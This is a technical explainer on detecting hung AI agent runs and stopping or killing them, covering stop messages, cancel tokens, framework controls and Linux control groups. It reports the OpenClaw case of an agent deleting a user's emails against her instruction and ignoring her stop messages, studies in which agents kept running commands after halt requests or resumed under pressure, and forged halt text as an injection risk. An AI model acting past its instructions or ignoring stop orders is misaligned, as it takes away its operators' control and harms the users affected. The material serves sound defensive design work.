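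Long silences are normal for some agents. Joshi points out that a model that is thinking and a provider that has failed look the same on the screen. A limit of about 30 seconds on silence works only for models that don't reason silently. Joshi recommends separate limits for the first piece of a reply and for the gaps between pieces, with more time for slow models. But the runtime may then wait three to five minutes before it first tries to reconnect a dead connection.

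The Hermes developers faced the same trade-off. An early version of their fix interrupted every agent after ten minutes, but they removed the limit before release because it would have ended legitimate long tasks.

To see how much the threshold matters, suppose the shop handles 1,000 runs a day and two of them hang. Of the 998 healthy runs, 1% go silent for more than five minutes and 0.1% for more than twenty. Each run raises at most one alarm.

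| Alarm after | Real hangs found per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Earliest warning of a hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | About 10 | About 1 in 6 | After 5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 2 | About 1 | About 2 in 3 | After 20 minutes |

Both thresholds catch both hangs, because a hung run stays silent. The longer threshold avoids nine false alarms a day but leaves the two affected customers waiting another fifteen minutes. Twelve alarms a day may be acceptable if each one only prompts the operator to check the run, but if each one kills the run, the five-minute threshold would end about 300 healthy runs a month.

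The ratio of false alarms to real ones also rises when the runtime improves. If the shop's engineers fixed most of the causes of hangs and only one run hung every ten days, the five-minute threshold would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. The monitor would work as well as before, but an operator would have good reason to start ignoring it.

One sensible approach is to warn of a possible hang early and kill the process only if the silence continues. Bernstein's *ProgressWatch*, which monitors coding agents, does this by checking whether their logs grow. By default, it reports a stall after 120 seconds without growth and kills the process after 300. These limits may suit agents that log constantly, but killing at five minutes would be too aggressive in the shop. The shop could also set a limit for each tool. A minute of silence from a refund tool that normally answers in two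 seconds is stronger evidence of a hang than five minutes of silence from a model working on a hard problem.

### What a heartbeat shows

A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence triggers an alarm. Whether it can reveal a hung run depends on which part of the program sends it. If a separate thread in the shop's runtime sends "alive" every ten seconds, it will keep doing so while the main loop waits for the payment service. The heartbeat then shows only that the process is alive, so a monitor that relied on it would not raise an alarm.

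OpenClaw's developers fixed a version of this mistake in their open-source agent. The agent locks a conversation while it works on it and removes the lock if the process holding it has died. When a model call hung, that process was OpenClaw's own gateway, which was also the program doing the check, so the check always found a living process and the lock stayed in place. The developers added a timer that releases any lock after five minutes by default, whether or not the process is alive.

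SNAGLINE's heartbeat file can mislead in a similar way. SNAGLINE updates the file's timestamp whenever it receives an event, and an external program can raise an alarm if the timestamp gets too old. But when SNAGLINE follows an agent's log, it also updates the timestamp each time it checks the log and finds nothing new. By that description, the timestamp would stay current while the agent hung, as long as SNAGLINE was running.

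A status display can also miss a hung run. Hawk, a tool from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, shows a run as "Stuck" when its containers are still active but Kubernetes, the software that manages them, reports a problem. Kubernetes may not report one when a container is just waiting for a payment service to respond.

The main loop could send the heartbeat itself after each step. The heartbeat would then stop during the hung refund, but also during any long, healthy step, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold. Nous Research's *RELEASE v0.8.0* takes a related approach for Hermes Agent, measuring the time since the last tool activity instead of the total running time. According to the release notes, only "truly idle" agents time out. An activity timer can't guarantee this, because a tool waiting for a slow bank may show no activity and still be about to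 finish.

A more useful heartbeat would include progress information, such as the number of completed steps and the current operation's name and start time. At 14:05, the shop's monitor could then show that the process was alive, but that run 7c2 had completed no steps since 14:00:01 and was waiting for the refund tool. The operator still couldn't be sure that the payment service would never respond, but would know which connection to investigate and which run to stop.

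## Why is a message telling the agent to stop not enough?

An operator who knows which run to stop will often first type "stop" in the chat window. The runtime may recognize the word as a command and end the run itself, or it may add the word to the conversation as text. In the second case, the run continues until the model processes the message and responds without requesting another action.

### From the keyboard to the model

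Suppose the shop recalls a faulty lamp and gives the agent a list of 40 customers to refund. The model requests five refunds per reply. During the second batch, the operator notices that the amounts are too high and types "Stop, these refunds are wrong."

If the runtime treats a stop message as text, it first has to deliver the message to the run in progress. The Antigravity user's message got stuck at this step. The model can then read the message only at the next request, after the current batch of tool calls finishes. The rest of the batch may go out before then, and if one refund call hangs, the model may never read the message.

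The model also has to interpret the message correctly. "Stop" could mean that the agent should abandon the list, skip one customer, or correct the amounts and carry on. Finally, the model has to comply by replying without a tool call. If it writes "Understood, I'm stopping" and adds one more refund call, the runtime will still issue the refund.

When the runtime carries out the stop, stopping no longer depends on how the model interprets a message. The stop can still fail, as it did when the refund hung and the flag went unread, but engineers can find the cause in the code and test the fix. A stop message is harder to test because the same wording can work with one model and fail with another.

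### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini. She later told the agent, in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that she couldn't get it to stop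 "until I killed all the processes on the host".

The number of emails deleted is uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports hundreds, but in a summary labeled as AI-generated. The rest of the story relies on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer acknowledged that the episode might not be real.

According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when a runtime summarizes older parts of a conversation that has grown too long for the model. Her method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. This would explain why the agent began deleting, but not why three messages sent after the deletions had started failed to stop it.

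One user replied that the word "stop" on its own aborts whatever OpenClaw is doing, and PC Gamer pointed out that Yue never sent the word alone. The code supports this explanation. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the runtime used to compare each whole message with a list of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. "STOP OPENCLAW" is not on that list, so the runtime would have handled it as ordinary text. This is an inference, because Yue's version of the program is unknown.

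The same user advised sending "stop" several times if several tasks were waiting, which suggests her messages may have been stuck in a queue. None of the accounts confirms this, and it is unclear whether the model read her messages and kept deleting, or didn't receive them while it was deleting.

Yue's original instruction had the same weakness as her stop messages because both were only text in the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that a rule in the agent's memory file effectively survives compaction. A gating hook on the delete command would have been stronger, because it would have worked regardless of what remained in the model's context.

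### How OpenClaw handles a stop message now

OpenClaw's developers responded by adding phrases to the list. The first change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", two of Yue's three messages, and made the runtime ignore punctuation at the end. It left out "do not do that", and a test checked that this phrase would not trigger an abort. The developers then added that phrase in test release 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026).

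OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of Yue's messages among the phrases that stop a run, but a phrase still works only if it is the whole message. By default, the runtime "steers" any other message into the run, which OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes as delivering it to the model after the current tool calls finish and before the next request. Users can change this default.

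| Message sent during a run | Setting | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|
| "stop openclaw" | Any | Aborts the run |
| "stop deleting my emails" | `steer` (default) | Lets the current tool calls finish, then gives the message to the model |
| "stop deleting my emails" | `followup` or `collect` | Holds the message until the run ends |
| "stop deleting my emails" | `interrupt` | Aborts the run, then starts a new one with this message |

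We can't infer what happened to Yue's messages from how steering works, because OpenClaw made steering the default only in an April 29 release, according to changelogs-info (2026), a site that collects release notes.

The new list makes a repeat of Yue's case less likely, but it still requires a frightened person to use the right words. "Stop deleting my emails" is less likely to stop the agent than "stop", even though it is clearer to a human reader. "Wait" was on the old list but isn't on the current one. Looser matching would cause false alarms, since a runtime that reacted to any sentence containing "stop" would abort when a user asked about a bus stop. A button avoids the problem because it has only one meaning.

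Part of OpenClaw's stop procedure still depends on the model. The documentation advises users to end background processes that the agent started earlier by asking the agent to run a kill command. The model then has to read that request and act on it.

### How often models obey

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured separately whether agents read a stop message and whether they obeyed it. The study defines a standard stop signal called `halt`, which consists of one line in a fixed format followed by a notice in plain English. The notice is a request for the agent to issue no further commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator. Under the standard, the agent may not continue just because its task is unfinished.

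In the main test, an agent had to run commands over SSH, a common way to control a remote machine, and report on a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After the agent's first or second command, the experimenter told it to halt. This instruction appeared at the end of the command's output in half of the 40 trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and none stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the check. When the halt was in the command output, no agent mentioned it. When it was in the conversation, where it was more visible, all 20 mentioned it but still finished the task.

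Munirathinam then repeated the test on a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the halt placed in the command output. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 trials, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. GPT-4o-mini, tested again for comparison, never stopped. All agents completed the task when there was no halt, so Gemini was not simply ending its runs early.

The study also tested a different request, a login notice saying that automated access is prohibited and requesting that the agent withdraw. The results were surprising for the three models that took both tests.

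| Model | Withdrew at login | Stopped during the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Of the three models, GPT-4o-mini obeyed the stop message most often at login but never stopped once it was working. Gemini obeyed least often at login but was the only one that stopped later. A team that tested only at the start of a task would have misjudged both models.

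These rates support only limited conclusions. The task was short and harmless, and an agent that runs two more read-only commands before reporting the halt may be wrapping up rather than disobeying. Munirathinam concedes this but counts it as a failure because the standard requires the agent to stop at once. Two extra commands hardly matter in a disk check, but two extra refunds would cost the shop money. Newer models have also replaced all three tested models and may behave differently.

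An agent can be right to ignore a halt message in tool output, because anyone who can put text in front of the agent could fake one. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could use the signal to manipulate agents. In the shop, a customer could paste a halt message into a complaint, and if the model obeyed every such message, any customer could shut down the support desk.

In the last experiment, Munirathinam took the decision to stop away from the model by adding runtime code that searched every tool result for the halt message and ended the loop when it found one. The code stopped all 120 runs across six models, on a task with simulated tools. When the same models had to stop on their own, they did so in only 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini's. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the code could hardly fail once the halt message arrived, but the code also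 produced no false stops in 60 runs without a halt message.

This code would not have helped with the hung refund, because it acts only when a tool returns a result. It would also stop the run if a customer pasted in a halt message. An operator's stop should therefore be sent through a channel that customers and tools cannot write to.

### When someone argues against the stop

In Munirathinam's tests, the only pressure against halting was an unfinished task. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds a person who wants the work to continue. The benchmark contains 1,072 simulated scenarios in 16 categories of failure, with 67 scenarios in the category that covers interruption. The settings include warehouse transport, laboratory equipment and dispensing medication.

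In each interruption scenario, someone clearly tells the agent to stop or pause before a pending operation. A second model, playing a user, then urges the agent to continue, arguing that the work is nearly done or a deadline is close. The second model is not allowed to claim that anyone has withdrawn the instruction. The agent fails if it continues, resumes without clearance, or acknowledges the pause while still calling tools.

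Jia and colleagues report that failures in this category were rare compared with those in the others. Llama-4-Maverick, one of four models that judged the results, scored agents as failing in 12.3% of runs on average. Ten of the twelve models tested failed less than 10% of the time, including three that never failed, but one failed in 91% of runs.

These results are more encouraging than Munirathinam's, though the two tests are hard to compare. The benchmark gives the agent tools for pausing and for checking whether a stop is in force, which makes a stop much harder to miss than a line at the end of a disk report. The scoring is also uncertain, because human reviewers who checked a sample of runs from the whole benchmark agreed with each other 80% of the time.

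Jia and colleagues examined four of the interruption failures closely. In all four, the agent continued or resumed work after an explicit stop, but never within its first two turns. Four cases are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that repeated pressure weakens an earlier instruction. Jia and colleagues recommend an interrupt latch, which disables the tools for continuing the work and which the agent cannot bypass. With the latch on, the operation would not run even if the user kept arguing with the model.

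Other researchers have found that some models act against an explicit instruction to allow a shutdown when a task is unfinished.

### What the theory of interruption proves

Two well-known papers examine whether an agent could have a reason to resist being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) considers agents that learn from rewards. If an interruption reduces such an agent's reward, the agent may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong define conditions under which interruptions do not bias the agent's long-run learning, and show that Q-learning, a standard learning method, can meet them. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming the agent will make the best choice afterwards, so the estimate is not biased when a person forces a different choice.

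*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, studies a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. Let U be the value of the action to the human, which the robot doesn't know. Acting is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth 0. If the human allows the action only when U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

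So waiting is never worse for the robot. Suppose a refund has an 80% chance of being right and a 20% chance of being wrong. A right refund gains the shop 10, and a wrong one loses it 20. Acting at once gains 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting for an operator who catches every mistake gains 8 on average. The advantage shrinks if the operator makes mistakes, and it disappears if the robot is certain that the refund is right.

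Both papers assume that the stop arrives and works. Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as something that directly overrides the agent's behavior, and the robot in the off-switch game waits while the human decides. Yue's agent did not wait for her, and her messages may never have reached the model during the deletions. If they were still in a queue, the agent could not have responded to them, even with ideal incentives.

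### What text is still good for

A message is better than a stop when the operator wants to change the work rather than end it. If the refunds are too high because the agent used the list price, the message "use the amount the customer paid" could let it finish the job correctly. OpenClaw's steering setting suits this if one more batch at the wrong price would do no serious harm.

It is unclear how reliably agents act on such corrections. Jia and colleagues tested this as a separate category, and their judge models gave very different results. Llama-4-Maverick found failures in 84.7% of the runs, while GPT-5.4, the main judge, rated the category as relatively low in failures. The operator should therefore check the next few refunds to see whether the correction worked.

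A stop message can also produce an orderly finish, because a model that is still running can list which customers have received their money and which have not, whereas a killed process leaves no explanation. Munirathinam sees a similar use for the halt, as a polite first request that also leaves a record of which agent received it and when.

The shop can get this benefit without relying on the model to obey. The operator first sets the gating hook to deny every new refund, then asks the agent to list what it has done. If the model ignores the request and calls the refund tool again, the hook blocks the call. If no list arrives within a minute, the operator can end the run and reconstruct the list from the payment service's records.

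## How does a runtime cancel a run, and how is one killed that does not respond?

Canceling a run gives its code time to close connections and save results, but killing it does not. A runtime should therefore cancel first and be ready to kill the run if its code doesn't respond.

### How a cancel request reaches waiting code

The stop flag failed to stop the hung refund because the loop checked it only between steps. A better design lets a stop request interrupt a step that is waiting. When the runtime starts a run, it creates a cancel token, a small object that records whether anyone has canceled the run and can wake waiting code. The runtime passes the token to every model request and tool.

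```
start_run(id, message):
    token = new CancelToken()
    running[id] = token              # lets "cancel 7c2" find the run
    conversation = [message]
    repeat:
        token.raise_if_canceled()
        reply = wait for model(conversation, token)
        if reply has no tool calls: return reply
        add reply to conversation
        for each call in reply:
            token.raise_if_canceled()
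            result = wait for run_tool(call, token)
            add result to conversation

refund(order, amount, token):
    connection = connect(payment_service)
    try:
        connection.send(order, amount)
        return wait for connection.answer(token)    # can raise Canceled
    finally:
        connection.close()
```

In this version, the operator presses Stop at 14:06:00 and the runtime cancels the token for run 7c2. The refund tool has been waiting for the payment service since 14:00:01. Cancelling the token interrupts the wait, which raises an exception instead of returning an answer. The `finally` block closes the connection, and the exception passes up to the loop and ends the run before another tool starts. This can take a few milliseconds. However, the payment service still has the request and may pay the refund.

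Code between the wait and the loop can also catch the exception and keep it from reaching the loop. If the refund tool retries after every error, it could treat the cancellation as a network failure and send the refund again. In Temporal, the workflow system behind T-Systems' stop button, a workflow can also ignore a cancel request by catching the error and not throwing it again, according to a reply in the forum thread *What's the difference between a terminating a workflow or cancelling it?*.

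Sometimes a developer wants a step to finish even if the run is cancelled. Python's standard library has a function, `shield`, that keeps a task running when someone cancels the code waiting for it. The shop could use it for the half second in which a tool writes a payment's reference number to the log. Shielding the whole refund would be a mistake, because the refund could then continue after the run had ended.

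### Waits and threads in Python

Many Python agents use asyncio, the standard library's event loop. If the runtime cancels a task while it is waiting at the keyword `await`, the event loop resumes the task with a `CancelledError`, even if the service it is waiting for, such as a payment service, hasn't responded. But if the task has only just started, it runs until it first tries to wait for something, according to *Cancellation and timeouts*, a guide for AnyIO, which is a library built on asyncio.

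Many older network libraries make blocking calls, so developers move these to a worker thread to keep the event loop free. The two versions look similar in code:

```
await new_client.post(url, refund)                       # a cancel interrupts the request
await asyncio.to_thread(old_client.post, url, refund)    # a cancel ends only the await
```

If the runtime cancels the second line, the loop stops waiting but the thread continues. Python has no way to cancel code running in a thread, according to AnyIO. In Python's standard thread pool, `cancel()` returns `False` for a call that has already started, as documented in *concurrent.futures*.

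The runtime then has to choose between waiting for the thread and abandoning it. According to AnyIO's *Working with threads*, a task waiting for a worker thread is shielded from cancellation by default, so a cancel takes effect only after the thread finishes. With `abandon_on_cancel=True`, the task can end at once and leave the thread behind. The default seems better for refunds, since the runtime won't report that work has ended while it is still running. But if the payment service hangs, the cancel may never take effect.

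Some developers try to stop a thread by forcing an exception into it. Caikit, a toolkit for serving AI models, does this through a low-level Python function. According to a comment in its source code, the exception appears only when the thread returns to the Python interpreter, so it cannot interrupt a call such as `time.sleep(9999999)`. It also cannot interrupt a thread stuck in a network library's blocking read.

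Timeouts have the same limitations because they usually work by canceling. Python's `wait_for` cancels a task that exceeds its time limit and then waits for the task to end, so a call with a ten-second limit can take longer. Before Python 3.7, `wait_for` reported the timeout immediately, even if the task was still cleaning up.

A stuck thread can keep the program from closing. Python waits for all the threads in a pool to finish before it exits, so a runtime that responds correctly to a cancel, saves its log and tries to quit could keep running because one refund request never got a response.

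### JavaScript's abort signal

JavaScript's version of the cancel token is the `AbortSignal`. Calling `abort()` changes the signal's state and notifies any code listening to it, but doesn't interrupt anything by itself. According to MDN, a reference site for web developers, an operation that supports aborting has to accept the signal and react to it. It usually rejects the pending promise, JavaScript's placeholder for a result that hasn't arrived.

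Google's *Cancel agent runs*, the cancellation guide for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), shows what tool developers must do to support this. Its example tool processes a list of items and checks the signal before each one. If someone has aborted the run, the tool returns the status "cancelled" and the number of items it has processed. With this check, a refund tool could stop after customer 12 of 40 and report how far it got, instead of going through all 40.

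The check also cannot stop the tool partway through an item. If the twelfth refund hangs, the tool never reaches the check before the thirteenth, so the developer has to pass the signal to the network request as well. Because JavaScript normally runs one piece of code at a time on its main thread, a long calculation there can delay the call to `abort()`.

### Why Java removed its method for stopping a thread

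Java originally let one thread end another by force. Its `Thread.stop` method threw a `ThreadDeath` error into the target thread, wherever it was in its execution.

Forcibly stopping a thread in Java could leave shared data inconsistent. Suppose a thread in the shop's runtime records a refund in two steps, first marking the order as refunded and then subtracting €48 from the day's balance. It holds a lock so that no other thread can read the records between the steps. If someone stopped the thread after the first step, Java released the lock, and other threads could read an order marked as refunded and a balance that was €48 too high.

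OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024), which officially explains why Java withdrew `Thread.stop`, warns that the damage to data could surface hours or days later. Catching the `ThreadDeath` error and repairing the data was impractical because the error could appear almost anywhere in the code, and a second one could interrupt the repair. The secure-coding rules from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) add that a forced stop can leak resources if the clean-up doesn't run.

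Java's developers deprecated `Thread.stop` in version 1.2 and made it fail unconditionally in version 20. Bateman's approved proposal, *Remove Thread.stop*, removes the method in version 26.

OpenJDK recommends a stop variable that the thread checks regularly, together with `Thread.interrupt`, which wakes a thread from many kinds of wait. Some waits don't respond to an interrupt, and OpenJDK says `Thread.stop` wouldn't have ended those either, so even that dangerous method would not reliably have freed the hung refund. If a thread is waiting on a known network connection, other code can close the connection to make the wait return immediately. The shop could do this if its refund tool kept a reference to the connection, but OpenJDK says that no technique works in general.

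### What the frameworks offer

Agent frameworks build their stop controls on these mechanisms, and the controls differ mainly in how much running work they let finish. In Google's ADK for TypeScript, one abort signal covers the whole run. The runtime checks it between steps, around callbacks and while a reply is streaming, and passes it to the Gemini model request and to tools on MCP servers. A developer can combine the operator's signal with a time limit, and whichever comes first ends the run.

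When a run is aborted, Google's runtime keeps the events it has already processed and discards those still in progress. If the payment service has accepted a refund but the tool's result hasn't yet become an event, the refund will be missing from the record. An agent that resumes from that record might request the refund again. The event stream ends without an error after an abort, so the calling program has to check its own abort signal to tell a canceled run from a finished one.

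Eino, an open-source framework for the Go language, lets the caller choose when a cancel takes effect. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes three modes. `CancelAfterChatModel` waits for the model's reply to finish. In the shop, an operator who noticed the €480 amount while the model was still writing could use this mode to keep the refund from starting. `CancelAfterToolCalls` lets the current tools finish, so the runtime can record their results. `CancelImmediate` takes effect without waiting for the reply or the tools.

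A run may never reach the chosen point, so CloudWeGo advises developers to add a time limit, after which Eino switches to immediate cancellation. The caller can find out whether the cancel worked as requested, Eino had to escalate, or the agent finished first. But Go has no way to kill a goroutine (its lightweight form of thread) from outside, so a tool that ignores the request can keep running even after an immediate cancel.

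Eino can also save a checkpoint when an operator stops an agent. The next start with the same identifier automatically resumes from that checkpoint. This is useful for a planned restart, but it could resume a run that the operator meant to end. The `WithSkipCheckpoint` option prevents Eino from saving the checkpoint.

OpenAI's Agents SDK for Python has two modes for cancelling a run, according to *Results*, a copy of the SDK's source code reference. By default, `cancel()` cancels the run's tasks and clears its queues, then marks the run as complete without waiting for the tasks to end. With `after_turn`, it only sets a flag. The model finishes its reply, the runtime executes the pending tool calls and saves the session, and the run stops before the next turn. If the operator chose this mode after seeing the €480 request, both the refund and the e-mail would still go out.

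In the JavaScript version of the same kit, the developer aborts a signal and then waits for `stream.completed`. OpenAI's *Streaming* advises against treating the run as settled before then, because the kit may still be saving data. The developer can later resume the unfinished turn from the saved state.

Temporal has separate cancel and terminate operations. The workflow's code gets a chance to clean up after a cancel but not after a terminate, which Temporal's *Interrupt a Workflow Execution* compares to killing a process.

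The comparison is accurate for the workflow but misleading for its tools. Temporal's server coordinates the work, while separate programs called workers carry it out in units called activities. According to a reply in the forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server ends the workflow without notifying the workers, so activities already running continue. Activities not yet started never begin. In the shop, terminating the workflow during the refund would prevent the e-mail but leave the refund tool running.

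A Temporal cancel can also fail to stop the refund. An ordinary activity receives cancel requests only if it sends regular heartbeats to the server, and a tool stuck in a blocking call can't send them unless another thread does so for it.

| Control | A refund call that is already running | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google's abort signal | Ends early only if the tool reacts to the signal | Processed events; the runtime discards unfinished ones |
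| CloudWeGo's `CancelImmediate` | The runtime does not wait for it to finish | A checkpoint, if the developer has configured one |
| CloudWeGo's `CancelAfterToolCalls` | Finishes, unless a time limit escalates the cancel | The tool's result, and possibly a checkpoint |
| OpenAI's `cancel()` in Python | Receives an asyncio cancellation | A run marked complete, perhaps with an incomplete record of the last turn |
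| OpenAI's `after_turn` in Python | Finishes, as do the other pending calls | A saved session and usage figures |
| Temporal's cancel | Receives the request if it sends heartbeats | The request in the history, plus the results of any clean-up |
| Temporal's terminate | Continues on the worker | A termination event in the history, with no clean-up |

These are the documented designs, and tests of such controls have found that some behave differently.

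A `cancel` method may stop only part of a run. In Pydantic's agent framework, calling `cancel` on a streamed reply stops only the current model response, and the run continues. A separate method, `AgentRun.cancel()`, ends the run.

A successful response to a cancel request may mean only that the request arrived. In Agno's *Cancel Agent Run*, the server's success code acknowledges "cancellation intent", and developers have to look up the run's stored status separately. The sample code in useworkflow.dev's *Stop Workflow* likewise returns `success: true` as soon as it delivers the stop signal, but the agent reads that signal only before its next step. A Stop button connected to either response should show "stopping".

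### Signals and child processes

When code doesn't respond to a cancel, the operating system can end the process running it. On Linux and macOS, a program requests this by sending the process a signal. The process can catch SIGTERM and clean up before exiting, or ignore it, but it cannot catch or ignore SIGKILL. After a SIGKILL, the kernel, the core of the operating system, ends the process and all its threads, including a worker thread stuck on a refund.

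By default, SIGTERM ends a Python program immediately, without running its `finally` blocks. To shut down cleanly, the shop's runtime would need a handler that cancels the run when the signal arrives. Even then, the program could hang on exit while waiting for the refund thread.

Killing a process doesn't normally kill the processes it started. Suppose the runtime starts a shell script, which starts a payment program. If the monitor sends SIGKILL to the script, the script ends, but the payment program keeps running, and Linux gives it a new parent, usually process 1. In Joshi's trials of a hard kill, the command died along with Crewroom, but Linux doesn't guarantee that.

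The runtime can reach more of the script's child processes by using a process group. It can put the script in a new group when it starts it, and every process the script creates joins that group by default. The command `kill -KILL -4101` then sends the signal to every process in group 4101. The minus sign before the number marks it as a group. This is often enough for a tool that only runs a few ordinary commands.

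But a child can leave its process group by calling `setsid` or `setpgid`. Programs that move themselves into the background often do this, and an interactive shell puts each job in its own group. So a test server that a coding agent starts in the background may keep running after the runtime kills the original group.

A monitor that uses a process number it recorded earlier could also kill an unrelated program, because the system reuses these numbers. Newer versions of Linux offer a safer reference, called a pidfd, that stays tied to one process.

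### Control groups and containers

Linux control groups, or cgroups, are a stronger way to keep track of a run's processes. A control group is a set of processes that the kernel manages together, for example to limit their memory. New processes start in their parent's control group, and calling `setsid` doesn't move them out of it. To leave, a process needs permission to write to the control group's files, and the runtime can withhold that permission.

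Since version 5.14, Linux has let an administrator kill an entire control group by writing "1" to a file called `cgroup.kill`. The kernel also kills processes that start while the kill is under way, which a monitor killing processes one by one from a list could miss. Another file, `cgroup.events`, contains the line "populated 0" once no live process remains in the group or its descendants.

A container usually combines a control group with its own list of process numbers. When the main process, which is number 1 on that list, dies, the kernel kills the rest. Docker's `stop` command first sends SIGTERM to the main process and, by default on Linux, sends SIGKILL after ten seconds. The main process ignores SIGTERM unless it has installed a handler, so a container without one keeps running for the full ten seconds and is then killed without cleaning up.

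Killing a container doesn't stop work that the agent started through another service on the same machine. If the agent can control Docker, it can start a second container outside its own. If it can add a scheduled job, the system's scheduler will run the job later in a different control group. The runtime has to either block these routes or keep a list of what the agent starts through them.

macOS has no control groups, so a coding agent that runs directly on a Mac usually has to rely on process groups or a virtual machine. Windows has job objects, which are similar to control groups.

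### Processes that SIGKILL does not end at once

SIGKILL does not immediately end a process that is waiting on an operation the kernel won't interrupt, most often a read or write on a failing disk or an unreachable network drive. `ps` marks such a process with the letter D. Linux records the signal but ends the process only when the operation returns. If the drive never responds, someone may have to disconnect it by force or restart the machine.

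The hung refund, by contrast, is waiting for an ordinary network reply, so it can be killed immediately. But if the refund tool were writing its log to an unreachable network drive, it could stay in state D long after the operator tried to kill it. Its control group would still show "populated 1", so a runtime that reported success as soon as it sent the signal would be wrong. Part of the interrupted write could also reach the drive once the drive recovers.

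### Stopping the refund run in steps

The shop now gives each run its own control group, and a small separate program, the supervisor, has permission to kill that group. The supervisor runs outside the group, so a hung run can't block it and it doesn't kill itself when it kills the group.

Run 7c2 has two processes. The refund is stuck on a worker thread in the runtime process, 4100. The order lookup tool earlier started a helper, 4117, which has left the original process group. The times are again invented.

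| Time | What happens | Processes left |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06:00.0 | The operator presses Stop. The supervisor marks the run as stopping, disables restarts and cancels the token | 4100, 4117 |
| 14:06:00.1 | The loop leaves its wait, saves the log and tries to exit, but Python waits for the refund thread | 4100, 4117 |
| 14:06:05.0 | The grace period ends. The supervisor writes "1" to `cgroup.kill` | The kernel ends both |
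| 14:06:05.1 | The supervisor reads "populated 0" | None |
| 14:06:05.2 | The screen shows "Local processes ended; refund outcome unknown" | None |

The supervisor's code is short:

```
stop(run):
    mark run as stopping and disable restarts
    run.token.cancel()
    wait up to 5 seconds for run.control_group to be empty
    if it is not empty:
        kill run.control_group
        wait up to 2 seconds for it to be empty
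    if it is empty: report "local processes ended"
    otherwise: report "stop failed" and list the processes left
```

The cancel was useful even though it didn't end the process. The loop saved its log in the first tenth of a second, so the operator can see which refund was in progress. The log might have ended earlier without the cancel. A process group kill would have missed the helper, and without the final check the supervisor would have had no evidence that the helper was gone.

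The right grace period depends on the tools. A healthy refund in the shop takes about two seconds, so five seconds leaves time for a tool written to check with the payment service whether the money has gone out. Eino's `CancelAfterToolCalls` with a five-second limit would also work here, because a healthy call could finish normally and a hung one would trigger the escalation. A grace period is harmful if the agent is deleting a database, so the operator should also have a button that kills the run immediately.

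Developers may have to write this sequence themselves. In the forum thread *Terminate workflow if cancelation failed*, a user proposed terminating a Temporal workflow if it had not canceled within a set number of seconds. According to the reply, Temporal has no single operation for this, but the user could add the check. The developer would also have to stop the activity on its worker, since terminating the workflow doesn't do that.

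### What a kill costs

A killed process loses whatever it held only in memory. If the agent had worked through 25 of the 40 recall refunds and kept its list of them only in memory, someone would have to rebuild that list from the payment service's records. Writing each result to disk as it arrives limits the loss to the current call.

Clean-up code doesn't run either. The kernel closes the process's files and network connections and frees its memory, but it doesn't delete temporary files, finish a half-written report or remove a lock stored in a database. That lock might prevent the next run from processing the customer's order. Locks that expire automatically help, though a lock that expires too early could let two runs refund the same order.

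Killing a process does the most damage when several runs share it. Suppose the shop's runtime handles 20 runs in each process, and the supervisor kills a run's process whenever the monitor raises its five-minute alarm. In the earlier example, the monitor raised about 12 alarms a day, two of them for refunds that had really hung. If each alarm came from a full process, the 12 kills would also end 12 × 19 = 228 other runs. With one run per process, the kills would end only the 12 runs that triggered the alarms.

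### Why each run should have its own process or container

A cancel works only if the code responds to it, and some code won't. Forcing a thread to end can damage data that other threads use, so Java withdrew the operation and Python never offered it. The process is therefore the smallest unit that the operating system can end safely without the code's help. Killing a process ends everything in it, so an operator can kill one run alone only if that run has its own process. Tools start further processes, so the run also needs a control group or container around them.

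This separation takes memory and start-up time. If the shop's 1,000 daily runs last ten minutes on average, about seven are active at once. Even if the busiest hour has five times as many, the 35 processes would need about 7 gigabytes at 200 megabytes each, which an ordinary server can provide. A service with 50,000 simultaneous chats would need 10,000 gigabytes at the same rate, so it would have good reason to run several chats in each process.

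Such a service could run the agent loops in one shared process and each risky tool call in its own process. An agent loop can usually handle a cancel because it waits asynchronously, and the supervisor can kill a stuck tool without interrupting the loop. A bug that freezes the shared event loop would still stall every run on it.

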